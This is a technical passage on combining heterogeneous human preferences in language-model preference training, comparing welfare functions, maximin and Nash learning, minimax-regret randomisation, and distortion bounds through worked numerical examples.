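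The paper measures utility relative to choosing between two responses at random. In the 70/30 example, always giving B leaves majority members 0.5 below that baseline and minority members 1.5 above it. If nobody may fall below the baseline, the policy has to give A half the time. The majority's total weight then rises from 0.7 to 0.9, which equals the minority's weight of 0.3 times its utility difference of 3 between the responses. The floor protects the majority here because maximizing average utility would leave that group below the baseline.

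The paper also computes the effect of floors using preferences fitted to the choices of 2,387 people who compared chatbot responses. When choices are nearly free of noise, both the policy with the highest average utility and anonymous RLHF leave some of these people worse off than random choice would. Floors prevent this but lower average utility, and most of the reduction comes from a small number of people whose floors bind. The calculation describes each person's preferences with only 15 features, so it may miss harms that depend on other features.

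Maximin lets the worst-off group, however small, block any change that would make it worse off. Splitting a population into finer groups can lower the minimum but never raise it, so whoever defines the groups has great influence over the result. Average utility avoids this problem because splitting a group leaves the sum unchanged.

### Setting weights openly and inferring them from decisions

A developer can publish its priorities before it trains a model, as hospitals do for emergencies. Echenique and colleagues cite New York State's 2015 guidelines for allocating ventilators in a pandemic, which state that the main goal is to save the most lives, so anyone who disagrees knows what to object to. *Algorithmic Impact* cautions that explicit weights and floors concentrate power in whoever sets them, but adds that anonymous RLHF already sets weights through the choice of raters.

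Few people have a view on whether $p$ should be 0.5 or 0.8. Zambrano points to earlier work with the economist Marc Fleurbaey that starts from the trade-offs an evaluator would accept. Suppose one person has a utility of 4 and another has 1. With $f(u)=u^p$, a small gain for the second person counts $4^{1-p}$ times as much as an equal gain for the first. An evaluator who would take at most 0.02 units of utility from the first person to give the second 0.01 has therefore chosen $p=0.5$, and one who would take at most 0.04 has chosen Nash welfare.

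The form of the welfare function also matters when the outcome is uncertain. Zambrano compares two treatments for three people when the state is good with probability 2/3 and bad with probability 1/3. Treatment $a$ gives them incomes of 4, 6 and 5 in the good state and 2 each in the bad one. Treatment $b$ gives them 3, 8 and 10 in the good state and 1 each in the bad one.

The geometric mean gives an expected value of 3.95 for $a$ and 4.48 for $b$, so the planner chooses $b$. The average logarithm ranks the outcomes within each state in the same order, but its expected value is 1.29 for $a$ and 1.22 for $b$, so the planner chooses $a$. The logarithm adds an aversion to risk that the planner may not have. Zambrano recommends using the equivalent outcome, here the geometric mean, because it separates attitudes to risk from attitudes to inequality.

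One can also infer weights from past decisions. Economists work out which welfare weights would make an existing income tax optimal, and a similar inference works in the 70/30 example. If a developer knows the stakes and deliberately chooses A, then $0.7\,w_{\text{maj}}$ must be at least $0.9\,w_{\text{min}}$, so a unit for a majority member counts at least 1.29 times as much as one for a minority member. If the same developer rejects another response from which the majority would gain 1 unit and the minority would lose 4, the ratio is at most 1.71. More decisions would narrow the range.

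Weights inferred this way reflect the developer's views only if the developer knew what each group stood to gain or lose and intended the result. A developer who shipped A because a pooled reward model scored it higher has not revealed any view about minorities. The inferred ratio is still useful then, because the developer can look at it and decide whether to defend it.

### Three early methods with an explicit objective

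In 2022 Michiel Bakker and colleagues at DeepMind fine-tuned a language model to write statements that people with different opinions could agree on, and used welfare functions from the $u^p$ family to combine predicted preferences. Three methods from 2024 built welfare functions or worst-group objectives into preference training more generally. All three are early work, tested on small models or in simulations.

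Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, study multi-party RLHF, in which the developers know which party (a person or a group) made each comparison. Party $m$'s utility from a policy π is its expected reward $V_m(\pi)$ over all prompts, so a loss on one prompt can be made up on another. The method first fits a reward function for each party. To save data, it assumes that all parties respond to the same few underlying features of a response and differ only in how much each feature matters to them. It then chooses

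$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_\pi\;\min_{\theta\in\Theta}\;W\big(V_1^\theta(\pi),\dots,V_M^\theta(\pi)\big),$$

where Θ contains all reward parameters that are plausible given the data and $W$ is average utility, Nash welfare or maximin. The inner minimum stops the policy from relying on rewards that the data barely support. The researchers prove that the loss from limited data shrinks at the same rate for all three choices of $W$, so statistical convenience gives no reason to prefer one of them.

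Their simulation had three prompts, nine responses and 24 parties in three clusters with different preferences. Half the parties supplied twice as many comparisons as the others. The researchers varied the smaller number from 150 to 3,000 and repeated each setting 100 times. The method came closer to the highest possible Nash welfare than separate fits for each party or either of two pooled fits. One of the pooled fits gave all parties equal total weight, and its error stayed large even with the most data, so unequal amounts of data cannot explain why pooling failed.

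The choice of zero affects this method as well. Nash welfare needs positive utilities, so the researchers add to every reward a constant greater than the largest absolute value the rest of the reward can take. They acknowledge that different constants can lead to different policies. In the summary example, where utilities go up to 4, the constant would have to be above 4. Nash welfare would then rank short or long above medium, even though it is supposed to avoid such lopsided outcomes.

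Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, apply maximin to groups that nobody has labelled. They do need to know which comparisons come from the same rater, and to choose the number of groups in advance. Their algorithm assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts that person's choices, refits each reward model on its own raters, and repeats these two steps until the groups settle. The objective for the policy is

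$$\max_\pi\;\min_g\;\mathbb E_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r_g(x,y)\big]-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

At each training step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the policy to raise it.

In a first test with GPT-2, an early language model, 80% of simulated raters preferred positive film reviews and 20% preferred short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but long reviews, while the maximin policy produced positive and shorter ones. A larger test used Tulu2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, with GPT-4 simulating raters from two groups with different tastes. The table shows how often a single reward model predicted each group's choices, and how often GPT-4 rated the trained policy's answers above the original model's.

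| Training raters, majority to minority | Reward accuracy, majority | Reward accuracy, minority | Win rate, majority | Win rate, minority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 54.8% | 48.0% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | – | – | 57.5% | 60.0% |

Accuracy for the minority clearly falls. The advantage of the maximin policy is less certain. The fairest comparison is with the 1:1 model, because the group-finding step used equal numbers of raters from both groups. The maximin policy led that model by 8 points for one group and 1.5 for the other, but the evaluation used only 50 prompts. On two other pairs of groups, it led by about 1 to 3 points.

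The maximin objective also depends on which group has the lowest average reward. Comparisons cannot establish this, because they leave the zero point of each group's reward model arbitrary. The affine theorem, published a year later, rules out maximin for this reason.

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, avoid this by comparing prediction errors instead of rewards. (They abbreviate the method as GRPO, which more often stands for an unrelated training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation.) Let $L_g(\pi)$ be the loss of direct preference optimisation on group $g$'s comparisons. The objective is

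$$\min_\pi\;\max_g\;L_g(\pi)=\min_\pi\;\max_{\alpha}\;\sum_g\alpha_g\,L_g(\pi),$$

where the weights $\alpha_g$ are non-negative and sum to 1. The algorithm draws a comparison, raises the weight of the group it came from in proportion to the exponential of the loss, and rescales the weights. It then updates the policy with that group's new weight. Groups that the policy predicts badly thus gain influence as training proceeds, and a correction for group size keeps small groups from being neglected.

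The main test used Gemma-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, and survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with 309 to 712 questions per country. For each question, the researchers treated a country's most popular answer as the winner and another answer, chosen at random, as the loser. Compared with ordinary training over five runs, a variant of the method reduced the loss and raised the accuracy for the worst-predicted country, and narrowed the gap between countries. Keeping just the most popular answer removes all disagreement within a country, so the test covers only national majorities.

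The policy in this test received the group's name along with the question, so it could answer differently for each country. A chatbot that does not know who is asking cannot do this. In the 70/30 example, any score gap raises the loss above ln 2 for the group that prefers the lower-scored option, so the method does best by scoring A and B equally, even if the minority stands to lose 100 instead of 3. Protecting the group with the largest prediction error is therefore different from protecting the group with the lowest utility. Ramesh and colleagues warn that the objective may be too conservative and suggest blending it with the average loss.

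Later work has widened the choice of objectives and made them easier to use. Zhong and colleagues list a 2026 extension by Lee and others that replaces fixed parties with users described by their context, and a 2025 method by Xiong and Singh that makes nonlinear welfare functions easier to optimise. The floors in *Algorithmic Impact* let developers choose a level of protection between average utility and maximin.

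### Proportional representation as a rival aim

All these methods try to make people better off by some measure. Kim and colleagues instead aim to give each opinion its share of the policy's responses. If a fraction $w_k$ of the population ranks response $y_k$ first, they want the policy to give $y_k$ a probability of at least $\alpha w_k$, with $\alpha$ as close to 1 as possible. They call this population-proportional alignment.

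Drawing a random person and giving their favourite response would achieve α = 1, but anonymous comparisons do not reveal how many people rank each response first. They do give an upper limit. If 60% of people prefer some other response to $y_k$, at most 40% can rank $y_k$ first. Let $u_k$ be the lowest share of wins that $y_k$ achieves against any alternative. The method sets

$$\pi(y_k)=\frac{u_k}{\sum_j u_j}.$$

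In the summary example, suppose raters always choose what is better for them and group 3 splits evenly between short and long. Medium beats each of the others by two thirds to one third, so the limits are 2/3 for medium and 1/3 each for short and long. The policy writes medium summaries half the time and short and long ones a quarter of the time each. Each length is the favourite of a third of readers, so short and long get 75% of their proportional share. Average utility is 1.17, compared with 1 for always writing medium and 1.33 for always writing short or long.

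Kim and colleagues prove that no method can combine proportionality with always choosing a response that beats every other by majority vote. Their method therefore has a setting that moves the policy gradually from proportionality towards the majority's choice. They tested it on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. The proportional version gave every film at least 49% of its proportional share, and its choices beat a randomly chosen film 60% of the time. Ordinary RLHF's choices did so 78% of the time, but it gave zero probability to some films that people ranked first.

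The trade-off was milder in a test with a language model of 3 billion parameters, in which GPT-4.1 simulated groups with different tastes in style. The proportional version gave every group at least 50% of its share, compared with 38% under direct preference optimisation. Its win rate over the original model was 84.0%, compared with 84.8% for direct preference optimisation. When the groups differed in expertise, this minimum share rose only from 13% to 14%. GPT-4.1 also judged which group each response suited, and the researchers say that errors in this step made the results less clear.

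Proportionality ignores how much people have at stake. In the 70/30 example, with raters who always choose what is better for them, the policy would give A 70% of the time. Compared with always giving B, this lowers average utility by 0.14 and each minority member's utility by 2.1 units on average. The method suits questions where people want their view represented among the answers, such as which films to recommend. It is much less suitable when an answer can do serious harm, because it would still give that answer to some users.

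## Choosing between responses when the data only bound their welfare

Suppose developers want to maximise average utility but have only one anonymous comparison from each rater. These comparisons don't determine the average gain from choosing response A over response B, but the developers can still work out the highest and lowest values it could have and use both to choose between the responses.

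Econometricians call this situation partial identification. The identified set of a quantity contains every value that would remain possible even with unlimited data of the same kind. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) complains that researchers often add assumptions until only one value is left, and calls the result "incredible certitude". Fitting a pooled reward model on the assumption that all raters have the same utilities is similar. Manski recommends reporting the whole set and choosing a policy that does reasonably well across it. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) calls this problem "ambiguity", as opposed to the uncertainty caused by a limited sample.

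### How much a win rate reveals about average utility

The calculation below is an illustration. It carries Manski's approach over to comparisons by analogy, without any test on a reward model.

We put each rater's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1, so a rater's gain $d$ from A over B lies between −1 and 1. We assume that the rater picks A with probability $\sigma(5d)$, where 5 is the sensitivity of choices to utility. A rater whose utilities for the two responses differ by 1 then picks the better one 99.3% of the time. If one unit in the chatbot example counts as 0.2 on this scale, the majority gains 0.2 from A, the minority loses 0.6, and the average gain is −0.04.

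Each rater corresponds to a point $(\sigma(5d),\,d)$ on a curve. A population's win rate and average gain are averages of such points, so the possible pairs fill the convex hull of the curve, the smallest convex region that contains it. At a win rate of 0.60, the average gain can be anywhere from about −0.05 to about 0.37.

Two populations reach these extremes. In the first, 70% of raters gain 0.35 from A and 30% lose the maximum of 1. In the second, 53.5% gain the maximum of 1 and 46.5% lose 0.35. A wins 60% of comparisons in both populations.

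For win rates $p$ between about 0.15 and 0.85, the edges of the region are parallel straight lines, and the bounds are

$$-0.21+1.60\,(p-0.5)\;\le\;\mathbb E[d]\;\le\;0.21+1.60\,(p-0.5).$$

The interval is 0.42 wide however many comparisons the developers collect. Its lower end reaches zero at a win rate of about 63%, and above that rate A is better on average in every population that fits the data. In the chatbot example, the win rate of 52.6% gives an interval from −0.17 to 0.25, so either response could be better on average.

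These figures depend heavily on the assumed sensitivity.

| Sensitivity | Chance of picking the better response with the whole scale at stake | Average gain from A at a 60% win rate | Win rate above which A must be better on average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 88% | 0.18 to 0.31 | 53% |
| 5 | 99.3% | −0.05 to 0.37 | 63% |
| 10 | 99.995% | −0.19 to 0.46 | 74% |
| Raters never err | 100% | −0.40 to 0.60 | 100% |

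Developers cannot infer the sensitivity from anonymous comparisons, so they have to justify a value on other grounds. They also have to assume that it is the same for everyone.

Further assumptions narrow the interval. If no rater can gain or lose more than half the scale, a 60% win rate implies an average gain between 0.06 and 0.15, so A is the better choice. In the chatbot example, however, the same assumption gives an interval from −0.02 to 0.07, which excludes the true value of −0.04. The assumption fails there because the minority loses 0.6, and the developers could not detect this from the comparisons. Under what Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility", stronger assumptions yield stronger conclusions but make them less believable.

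Collecting better data is a safer way to narrow the interval. If every rater in the chatbot example gave two independent answers about A and B, the interval would shrink to between −0.13 and 0.20, which still includes zero. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) studies how many repeated answers per person are enough to recover the ranking by average utility. Until developers have enough repeated answers, they need a way to choose between responses using only the interval.

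### A prior, the worst case or the largest regret

A Bayesian developer assigns probabilities to the populations that could have produced the data. Suppose A wins 60% of comparisons with B and the developer considers two explanations. Either every rater gains 0.08 from A, or 70% gain 0.35 and 30% lose 1. The developer should pick B if the second explanation has a probability above 61%. Both explanations predict the same win rate, so further comparisons will never change the odds between them.

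*Policy Learning with New Treatments* (Higbee, 2023) notes that treatment choice has this weakness in general, since without identification the prior keeps a substantial influence even in large samples. A prior is still a good tool if developers have evidence to base it on, such as money ratings for similar prompts. Without such evidence, two developers could draw opposite conclusions from the same data, and neither could show that the other was wrong.

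Maximin over states of the world picks the response whose worst possible welfare is highest. Its choice depends on how the developers measure welfare. If they measure it as a gain over B, A's welfare could be as low as −0.05 while B's is always 0, so maximin keeps B until the win rate passes 63%. If they measure it as a level of utility, B's worst case is 0, because everyone might get a utility of 0.08 from A and 0 from B. A's average utility is at least 0.08 at this win rate, so maximin picks A.

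Ambiguity regret avoids this problem because it compares the two responses within the same population, so any constant added to a person's utilities cancels out. It also accounts for missed opportunities, which maximin over gains does not. Higbee used minimax regret to set prices for connecting rural Kenyan households to the electricity grid. An experiment had offered four prices, and Higbee bounded demand at other prices by assuming that demand falls at a slowing rate as the price rises. The resulting policy gave more than 97% of the population a price that was not offered in the experiment.

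### The minimax-regret rule for two responses

Suppose the average gain from choosing A over B lies in $[-L,U]$, where $L,U>0$, and the policy chooses A with probability $q$. If the true gain $g$ is positive, always choosing A is best, and the policy falls short of that by $(1-q)g$, which is at most $(1-q)U$. If $g$ is negative, always choosing B is best, and the policy falls short by $q|g|$, which is at most $qL$.

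Raising $q$ lowers the first maximum and raises the second, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal:

$$(1-q)\,U=q\,L\quad\Longrightarrow\quad q=\frac{U}{U+L},\qquad \text{largest regret}=\frac{UL}{U+L}.$$

Manski proved in 2007 that this is the only probability that minimises the largest regret when the planner knows the bounds. The usual formula uses separate bounds on each treatment's mean outcome. Comparisons bound only the difference between two responses, but those bounds are enough to derive the result.

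The next table applies the rule to the illustration with a sensitivity of 5.

| Win rate of A | Average gain from A | Probability of choosing A | Largest regret under the rule | Largest regret if the policy always chooses A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | −0.21 to 0.21 | 50% | 0.106 | 0.212 |
| 52.6% | −0.17 to 0.25 | 60% | 0.102 | 0.171 |
| 60% | −0.05 to 0.37 | 88% | 0.046 | 0.053 |
| 65% | 0.03 to 0.45 | 100% | 0 | 0 |

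Mixing the responses helps most when the vote is close. In the chatbot example, the rule chooses A 60% of the time. Its actual regret is 0.6 × 0.04 = 0.024, compared with 0.04 for a policy that always follows the pooled reward model.

A developer who does not randomise should choose A whenever $U$ exceeds $L$. Because the curve is symmetric, this happens exactly when A wins more than half of the comparisons, which is also when the pooled model chooses A. So if a developer choosing between two responses knows nothing about the stakes beyond the win rate, following the majority is the best deterministic rule by the standard of ambiguity regret. The pooled model picks the wrong response in the chatbot example, but any deterministic rule that picked B there would risk a larger loss in another population with the same data.

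The drift penalty can produce a similar mixture by accident. If the starting model gives both responses equal probability and τ is 0.25, the trained policy chooses A 60% of the time when A's win rate is 52.6% and 84% of the time when it is 60%, close to the 60% and 88% in the table. But developers choose τ for other reasons, so they cannot rely on the penalty to produce this mixture.

If raters never err, the interval runs from $-(1-p)$ to $p$, and the rule chooses A with probability $p$. The proportional method of Kim and colleagues does the same with two responses. Minimax ambiguity regret therefore gives the proportional rule, which ignores stakes, when the data contain no information about stakes.

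### Estimated bounds and multiple optimal rules

Developers can only estimate win rates, and sampling error complicates the choice. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, study a planner who sees normally distributed estimates and decides what share of a population should get a new policy. In one example, the planner has an estimate, with standard error $s$, of the policy's effect in a neighbouring country and assumes that the effect at home differs from the true effect there by at most $k$.

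Their results give little hope that decision theory will select one rule. Admissibility, the weakest standard criterion, excludes a rule only if another rule does at least as well in every state and better in some. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that every rule is admissible when even perfect estimates could leave the sign of the effect open. For each state where the sign is open, another state produces the same data but has the opposite best action. A rule that treats more people therefore does better in one of these states and worse in the other.

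Maximin does select a rule, but it can be the one described earlier that keeps the status quo whatever the data. In states where the new policy is no better than the status quo, no rule can beat keeping the status quo. If the status quo does no worse in the remaining states than in these, no rule can have a better worst case.

If $k$ is below about 1.25 standard errors, the only optimal rule under minimax regret is to adopt the new policy whenever the estimate is positive. If $k is larger, infinitely many rules are optimal, and those in which the share treated rises with the estimate all randomise for some data. One of them follows a smooth curve and always randomises. Another treats nobody when the estimate is below a cutoff $-\rho$, everybody when it is above $\rho$, and a linearly increasing share in between.

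The choice of rule can change how many people are treated. With $k$ = 18.75 and $s$ = 3.9, which Montiel Olea and colleagues take from a real application, an estimate of 19 means treating everybody under the straight-line rule and about 91% under the smooth rule. They favour the straight-line rule because it randomises over the narrowest range of estimates. In this example, the straight-line rule also approaches $U/(U+L)$ as the data become more precise, unlike the smooth rule.

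These theorems assume normal data, so they don't apply directly to reward models. But the interval in the illustration has the same form as the one in the theorems, with $k$ = 0.21. By rough analogy, developers should follow the majority when they have about 22 comparisons or fewer. With more, they should randomise when the vote is close.

More data leads to more deliberate randomising because, with few comparisons, chance already decides many close votes. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, find a related effect in medical prediction among planners who fit a misspecified model and act as if its predictions were accurate. These planners' largest regret commonly stays above zero even with unlimited data, and it is sometimes smaller in finite samples, because noise can push a wrong prediction over the decision threshold. In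 the chatbot example, a majority vote among 11 random raters correctly picks B 43% of the time, whereas a vote among millions of raters would almost never pick it.

### Distortion and Nash learning

Research on reward learning usually measures the loss from missing information by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a method attains. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) introduced this measure to the field. Its theorems are directly about preference training. They assume utilities between 0 and 1 and Bradley–Terry choices with sensitivity β, and they consider one prompt at a time.

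They prove that Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed in 2024, has the lowest possible distortion. The method treats training as a game between two policies. Each policy produces a response, a random rater picks the better one, and each policy is trained to win as often as possible. The goal is an equilibrium, a policy that no rival beats more than half the time.

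If one response beats every other by majority, the equilibrium policy always gives that response; otherwise it randomizes among responses. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time and C beats A 55% of the time. The equilibrium policy gives A 57% of the time, B 14% and C 29%, and wins half of its comparisons against each response. Kim and colleagues point out that a single score per response cannot represent this kind of cycle.

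The bound on distortion follows from one inequality. For positive gains, the logistic curve lies below its tangent at zero and above the straight line that joins its values at 0 and at β. For any utilities $u$ and $v$ between 0 and 1, this gives

$$\sigma(\beta(u-v))-\tfrac12\;\le\;\beta\Big(\tfrac14\,u-\ell\,v\Big),\qquad \ell=\frac{\sigma(\beta)-\frac12}{\beta}.$$

The right side is linear, so the inequality also holds when $u$ and $v$ are average utilities and the left side uses the win rate. The Nash policy wins at least half of its comparisons against every rival, including the policy with the highest average utility $W^*$. The left side is then at least zero, and the Nash policy's average utility $W$ must satisfy

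$$\frac{W^*}{W}\;\le\;\frac{1}{4\ell}\;=\;\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}.$$

No method can guarantee a better ratio if each rater supplies one comparison. To prove this, Gölz and colleagues construct a population in which every response wins exactly half of its comparisons. For example, suppose β = 5 and 2.5% of people have a utility of 1 for one special response and 0 for the rest, while everyone else has a utility of 0 for the special response and 0.01 for the rest. The special response then has about 2.5 times the average utility of any other. Since all win rates are equal, a method can pick it only by chance, and with many responses will nearly always pick another.

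Standard training has weaker guarantees. If drift from the starting model is not limited, its distortion is at most the square of the Nash bound, and for large β it is at least about β, which is about twice the Nash bound.

| Sensitivity β | Distortion of Nash learning | Upper bound for standard training without a drift limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

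Gölz and colleagues suggest a sensitivity of about 4.6, at which a rater prefers the worst possible response to the best 1% of the time. Nash learning then attains at least 43% of the best achievable average utility, a guarantee they consider quite reasonable.

With a limit on drift, the distortion of standard training can grow exponentially in β. The proof uses three responses. For example, let β = 5, and suppose 97.5% of people have utilities of 0.2, 0 and 1 for responses $a$, $b$ and $c$, while the other 2.5% have 0, 1 and 0. Response $a$ wins 3.0% of its comparisons with $c$, and $b$ wins 3.1%, so if nearly all comparisons involve $c$, the reward model scores $b$ slightly higher than $a$. Suppose also that the starting model almost never produces $c$ and the drift limit prevents training from changing that. Training then favors $b$ over $a$, although $b$ has an average utility of 0.025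 and $a$ has 0.195. In a direct comparison, 71% of raters would have preferred $a$. Nash learning avoids this mistake because it compares the policy with others under the same drift limit, so the outcome depends on the comparison between $a$ and $b$.

In the example, $c$ must make up more than 99% of the responses in the comparison data but almost none of the starting model's output. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues show in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that this mismatch causes the exponential growth. When standard training is run with a cap on the size of rewards, distortion in a representative case grows roughly in proportion to $\beta B$, where $B$ limits how far the two response distributions differ on a logarithmic scale. If the distributions are the same, this training matches the best possible distortion up to a constant factor. Developers who collect comparisons of their own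 starting model's responses should therefore be much safer than those who reuse comparisons of another model's responses.

### A ratio or a difference

Distortion uses ratios and regret uses differences, so the same mistake can be large on one measure and small on the other. In the population with the special response, choosing another response lowers average utility from 0.025 to 0.010, a ratio of 2.5 but a difference of only 0.015. A method that attains 0.6 when 1 is possible has a smaller ratio, 1.67, but a larger difference, 0.4.

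The ratio also depends on where the zero of utility is. In the chatbot example, suppose the majority has utilities of 0.2 for A and 0 for B, and the minority has 0 for A and 0.6 for B. Average utility is 0.14 for A and 0.18 for B, a ratio of 1.29. Raising all the majority's utilities by 0.8 and all the minority's by 0.4 changes no one's choices, but the averages become 0.82 and 0.86, a ratio of 1.05. The difference stays at 0.04. Regret is therefore easier to interpret for developers who have only comparisons. A ratio makes sense if a utility of zero has a clear meaning, such as a response that is of no use to anyone.

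Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, prove a bound on the difference that applies to Nash learning. With unlimited comparisons, the loss is at most

$$\Big(\frac{1}{4\ell}-1\Big)\Big(\mathbb E\big[\max_y u(y)\big]-W^*\Big).$$

The second bracket is how much average utility would rise if everyone received their own favourite response instead of the best common policy. If nearly everyone has the same favourite, and the drift limit allows the policy to give it, the loss is close to zero whatever the sensitivity. In the chatbot example, the bracket is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 and the bound is 0.21, about five times the actual loss of 0.04.

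The worst case may also be far from typical. Brodkey and colleagues used people's ratings of four coffees, simulated one comparison per person for training and measured welfare with held-out ratings. The ratio for the worst-served group was 1.28 under Nash learning and 1.08 under their own method, which can serve different coffees to members of different groups.

*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) objects that Nash learning is inherently pessimistic because it guards against an adversarial opponent, which may be the wrong goal for a language model. This is a reasonable objection, since no adversary picks the population of users. However, pessimism about rival policies differs from pessimism about stakes. Nash learning mixes responses because majorities form a cycle, while minimax regret mixes them because the stakes are unknown. With only two responses there can be no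 cycle, so Nash learning gives A every time once A wins more than half of the comparisons, whereas the minimax-regret rule in the illustration keeps mixing until A wins 63%.

### Dependence on the menu

A response's regret is how far it falls short of the best available response, so the choice can depend on which other responses are available. Suppose two populations would produce the same comparisons and have the following average utilities.

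| | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Population 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Population 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Adding a response that neither rule chooses can reverse how they rank the other responses. If only A and B are available, A's largest regret is 0.2 and B's is 0.3, so the deterministic rule picks A and the randomised rule gives A 60% of the time. Adding C raises the best achievable utility in population 1, which increases A's largest regret to 0.4. B's stays at 0.3 and C's is 0.7, so the deterministic rule switches to B. The randomised rule now gives A 20% of the time, B 80% and C never.

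This is awkward for language models, which can produce endlessly many responses. Whoever draws up the list can influence the result, even without bad intentions. One reply is that C is a real opportunity in population 1, so a developer who ignores it underestimates how far A's welfare could fall short of the best available. That reply works only for responses that the model could give. Developers could therefore fix the list before they see the data and restrict it to responses within the drift limit. Gölz and colleagues restrict their benchmark to such responses.

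Adding a response to the data can also reverse the pooled reward model's ranking. A Bayesian developer avoids this problem because adding C to the list doesn't change the expected welfare of A or B. Nash learning without a drift limit avoids this particular reversal, because an equilibrium that never uses C remains an equilibrium when C is removed. Developers who cannot accept menu dependence therefore have a reason to prefer using a prior, if they can defend one.

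### Why randomise?

Randomising between two responses never beats the better one in any single population, because its average utility is a weighted average of theirs. A Bayesian gains nothing from it. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) notes that laws or norms of "equal treatment of equals" often forbid it. Two people who ask a chatbot the same medical question could reasonably object if a lottery gave one of them the worse answer.

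Manski defends splitting a population between treatments as a form of diversification. A planner who treats everyone alike risks making the same mistake for the whole population, and splitting limits the size of either possible mistake. For a chatbot, the strength of this argument depends on how errors are related across prompts. If the pooled model errs on different prompts for unrelated reasons, its errors are already spread out. But if the same minority loses on every prompt, always following the majority puts all the risk on that minority, and mixing responses reduces that risk.

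The practical objection to randomising is also weaker for language models than for public policy. A government may find it costly to run two programmes, but a language model already draws its responses at random, so developers would only have to choose the probabilities deliberately. They could still rule out randomising where consistency matters, such as in medical advice, and accept a larger worst-case regret there. In the illustration, ruling it out increases worst-case regret by only 0.007 at a win rate of 60%, but by 0.106 when the vote is tied.

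The amount of randomising also depends on how developers penalise regret. *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (2023) studies planners who minimise worst-case expected squared regret, which penalises large losses more heavily. The best rule then always splits the population, however narrow the identified set, and the shares change smoothly as the evidence strengthens.

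A formal ban on lotteries would not prevent rules that behave like them. Montiel Olea and colleagues note that a deterministic rule can imitate a lottery by using irrelevant details of the data, for instance by choosing response A whenever the number of comparisons is even. Such a rule has nearly the same regret as an open lottery but is harder to explain to the people it affects.

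## Setting one policy for groups it cannot tell apart

The previous section's case for randomising relied on the developers not knowing the stakes. Suppose now that they know exactly what each rater type gains or loses, but the deployed model receives only the prompt and cannot tell who wrote it. Any policy then leaves some type with regret, and the developers have to decide how to divide that regret among the types.

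Kitagawa and colleagues study this problem for treatment rules that can use only the subset $W$ of the covariates $X$ in the trial data. Their planner can calculate how each group will fare but cannot treat the groups differently.

### Penalising unequal regret

A planner who maximises mean welfare minimises mean group regret. Kitagawa and colleagues replace the mean with

$$L(\delta)=\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{Reg}(X,\delta)^{\alpha}\big],\qquad \alpha\ge 1,$$

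where $\mathrm{Reg}(x,\delta)$ is the regret of group $x$ under the rule δ. With α = 1 this is mean regret. With α above 1, one group's regret of 2 counts for more than two equally large groups' regrets of 1, so the planner is averse to regret and will accept a higher mean to avoid concentrating it.

The loss separates into a mean and a penalty for inequality:

$$\big(\mathbb E[\mathrm{Reg}^{\alpha}]\big)^{1/\alpha}=\mathbb E[\mathrm{Reg}]\,\big(1+I_\alpha\big).$$

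The left side is the regret that, if every group had it, the planner would consider as bad as the groups' actual regrets. $I_\alpha$ is an inequality index that Anthony Atkinson introduced for incomes in 1970, applied here to regret. It is zero when all groups have the same regret.

In the German mentoring trial, mentoring helped adolescents of low socioeconomic status but hurt those of higher status, possibly because it displaced time they would have spent with their parents or on other useful activities. The table compares three rules that ignore status.

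| Share mentored | Regret, low status | Regret, higher status | Mean regret | $I_2$ | $I_3$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| 88% | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| 82% | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

The best policy is to mentor everybody for α = 1, 88% for α = 2 and 82% for α = 3. With α = 2, mentoring everybody scores 0.12 × 1.36 ≈ 0.163 and mentoring 88% scores 0.14 × 1.08 ≈ 0.151. If only the largest regret counted, the planner would mentor about 75%, which leaves both groups with a regret of about 0.16.

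Kitagawa and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. When α exceeds 1, the best rule treats only a fraction of the people who look alike to the planner, unless the treatment helps all of them or harms them all. This holds even if the planner knows every group's average effect, so it does not depend on sampling error or ambiguity.

### The rule for two groups

The same algebra applies to a language model if the developers know the utilities. This is an analogy, since the theorem concerns treatments and nobody has tested the rule on a reward model. Suppose a share $s$ of users gains $a$ from response A over response B, the rest lose $b$, and the policy gives A with probability $q$. The first group's regret is $(1-q)a$ and the second's is $qb$. With α = 2, the loss is

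$$s\,a^2(1-q)^2+(1-s)\,b^2q^2.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $s\,a^2(1-q)=(1-s)\,b^2q$, and therefore

$$q=\frac{s\,a^2}{s\,a^2+(1-s)\,b^2}.$$

In the 70/30 example, this is 0.7/(0.7 + 2.7), or about 0.21. For other values of α above 1, the same steps give

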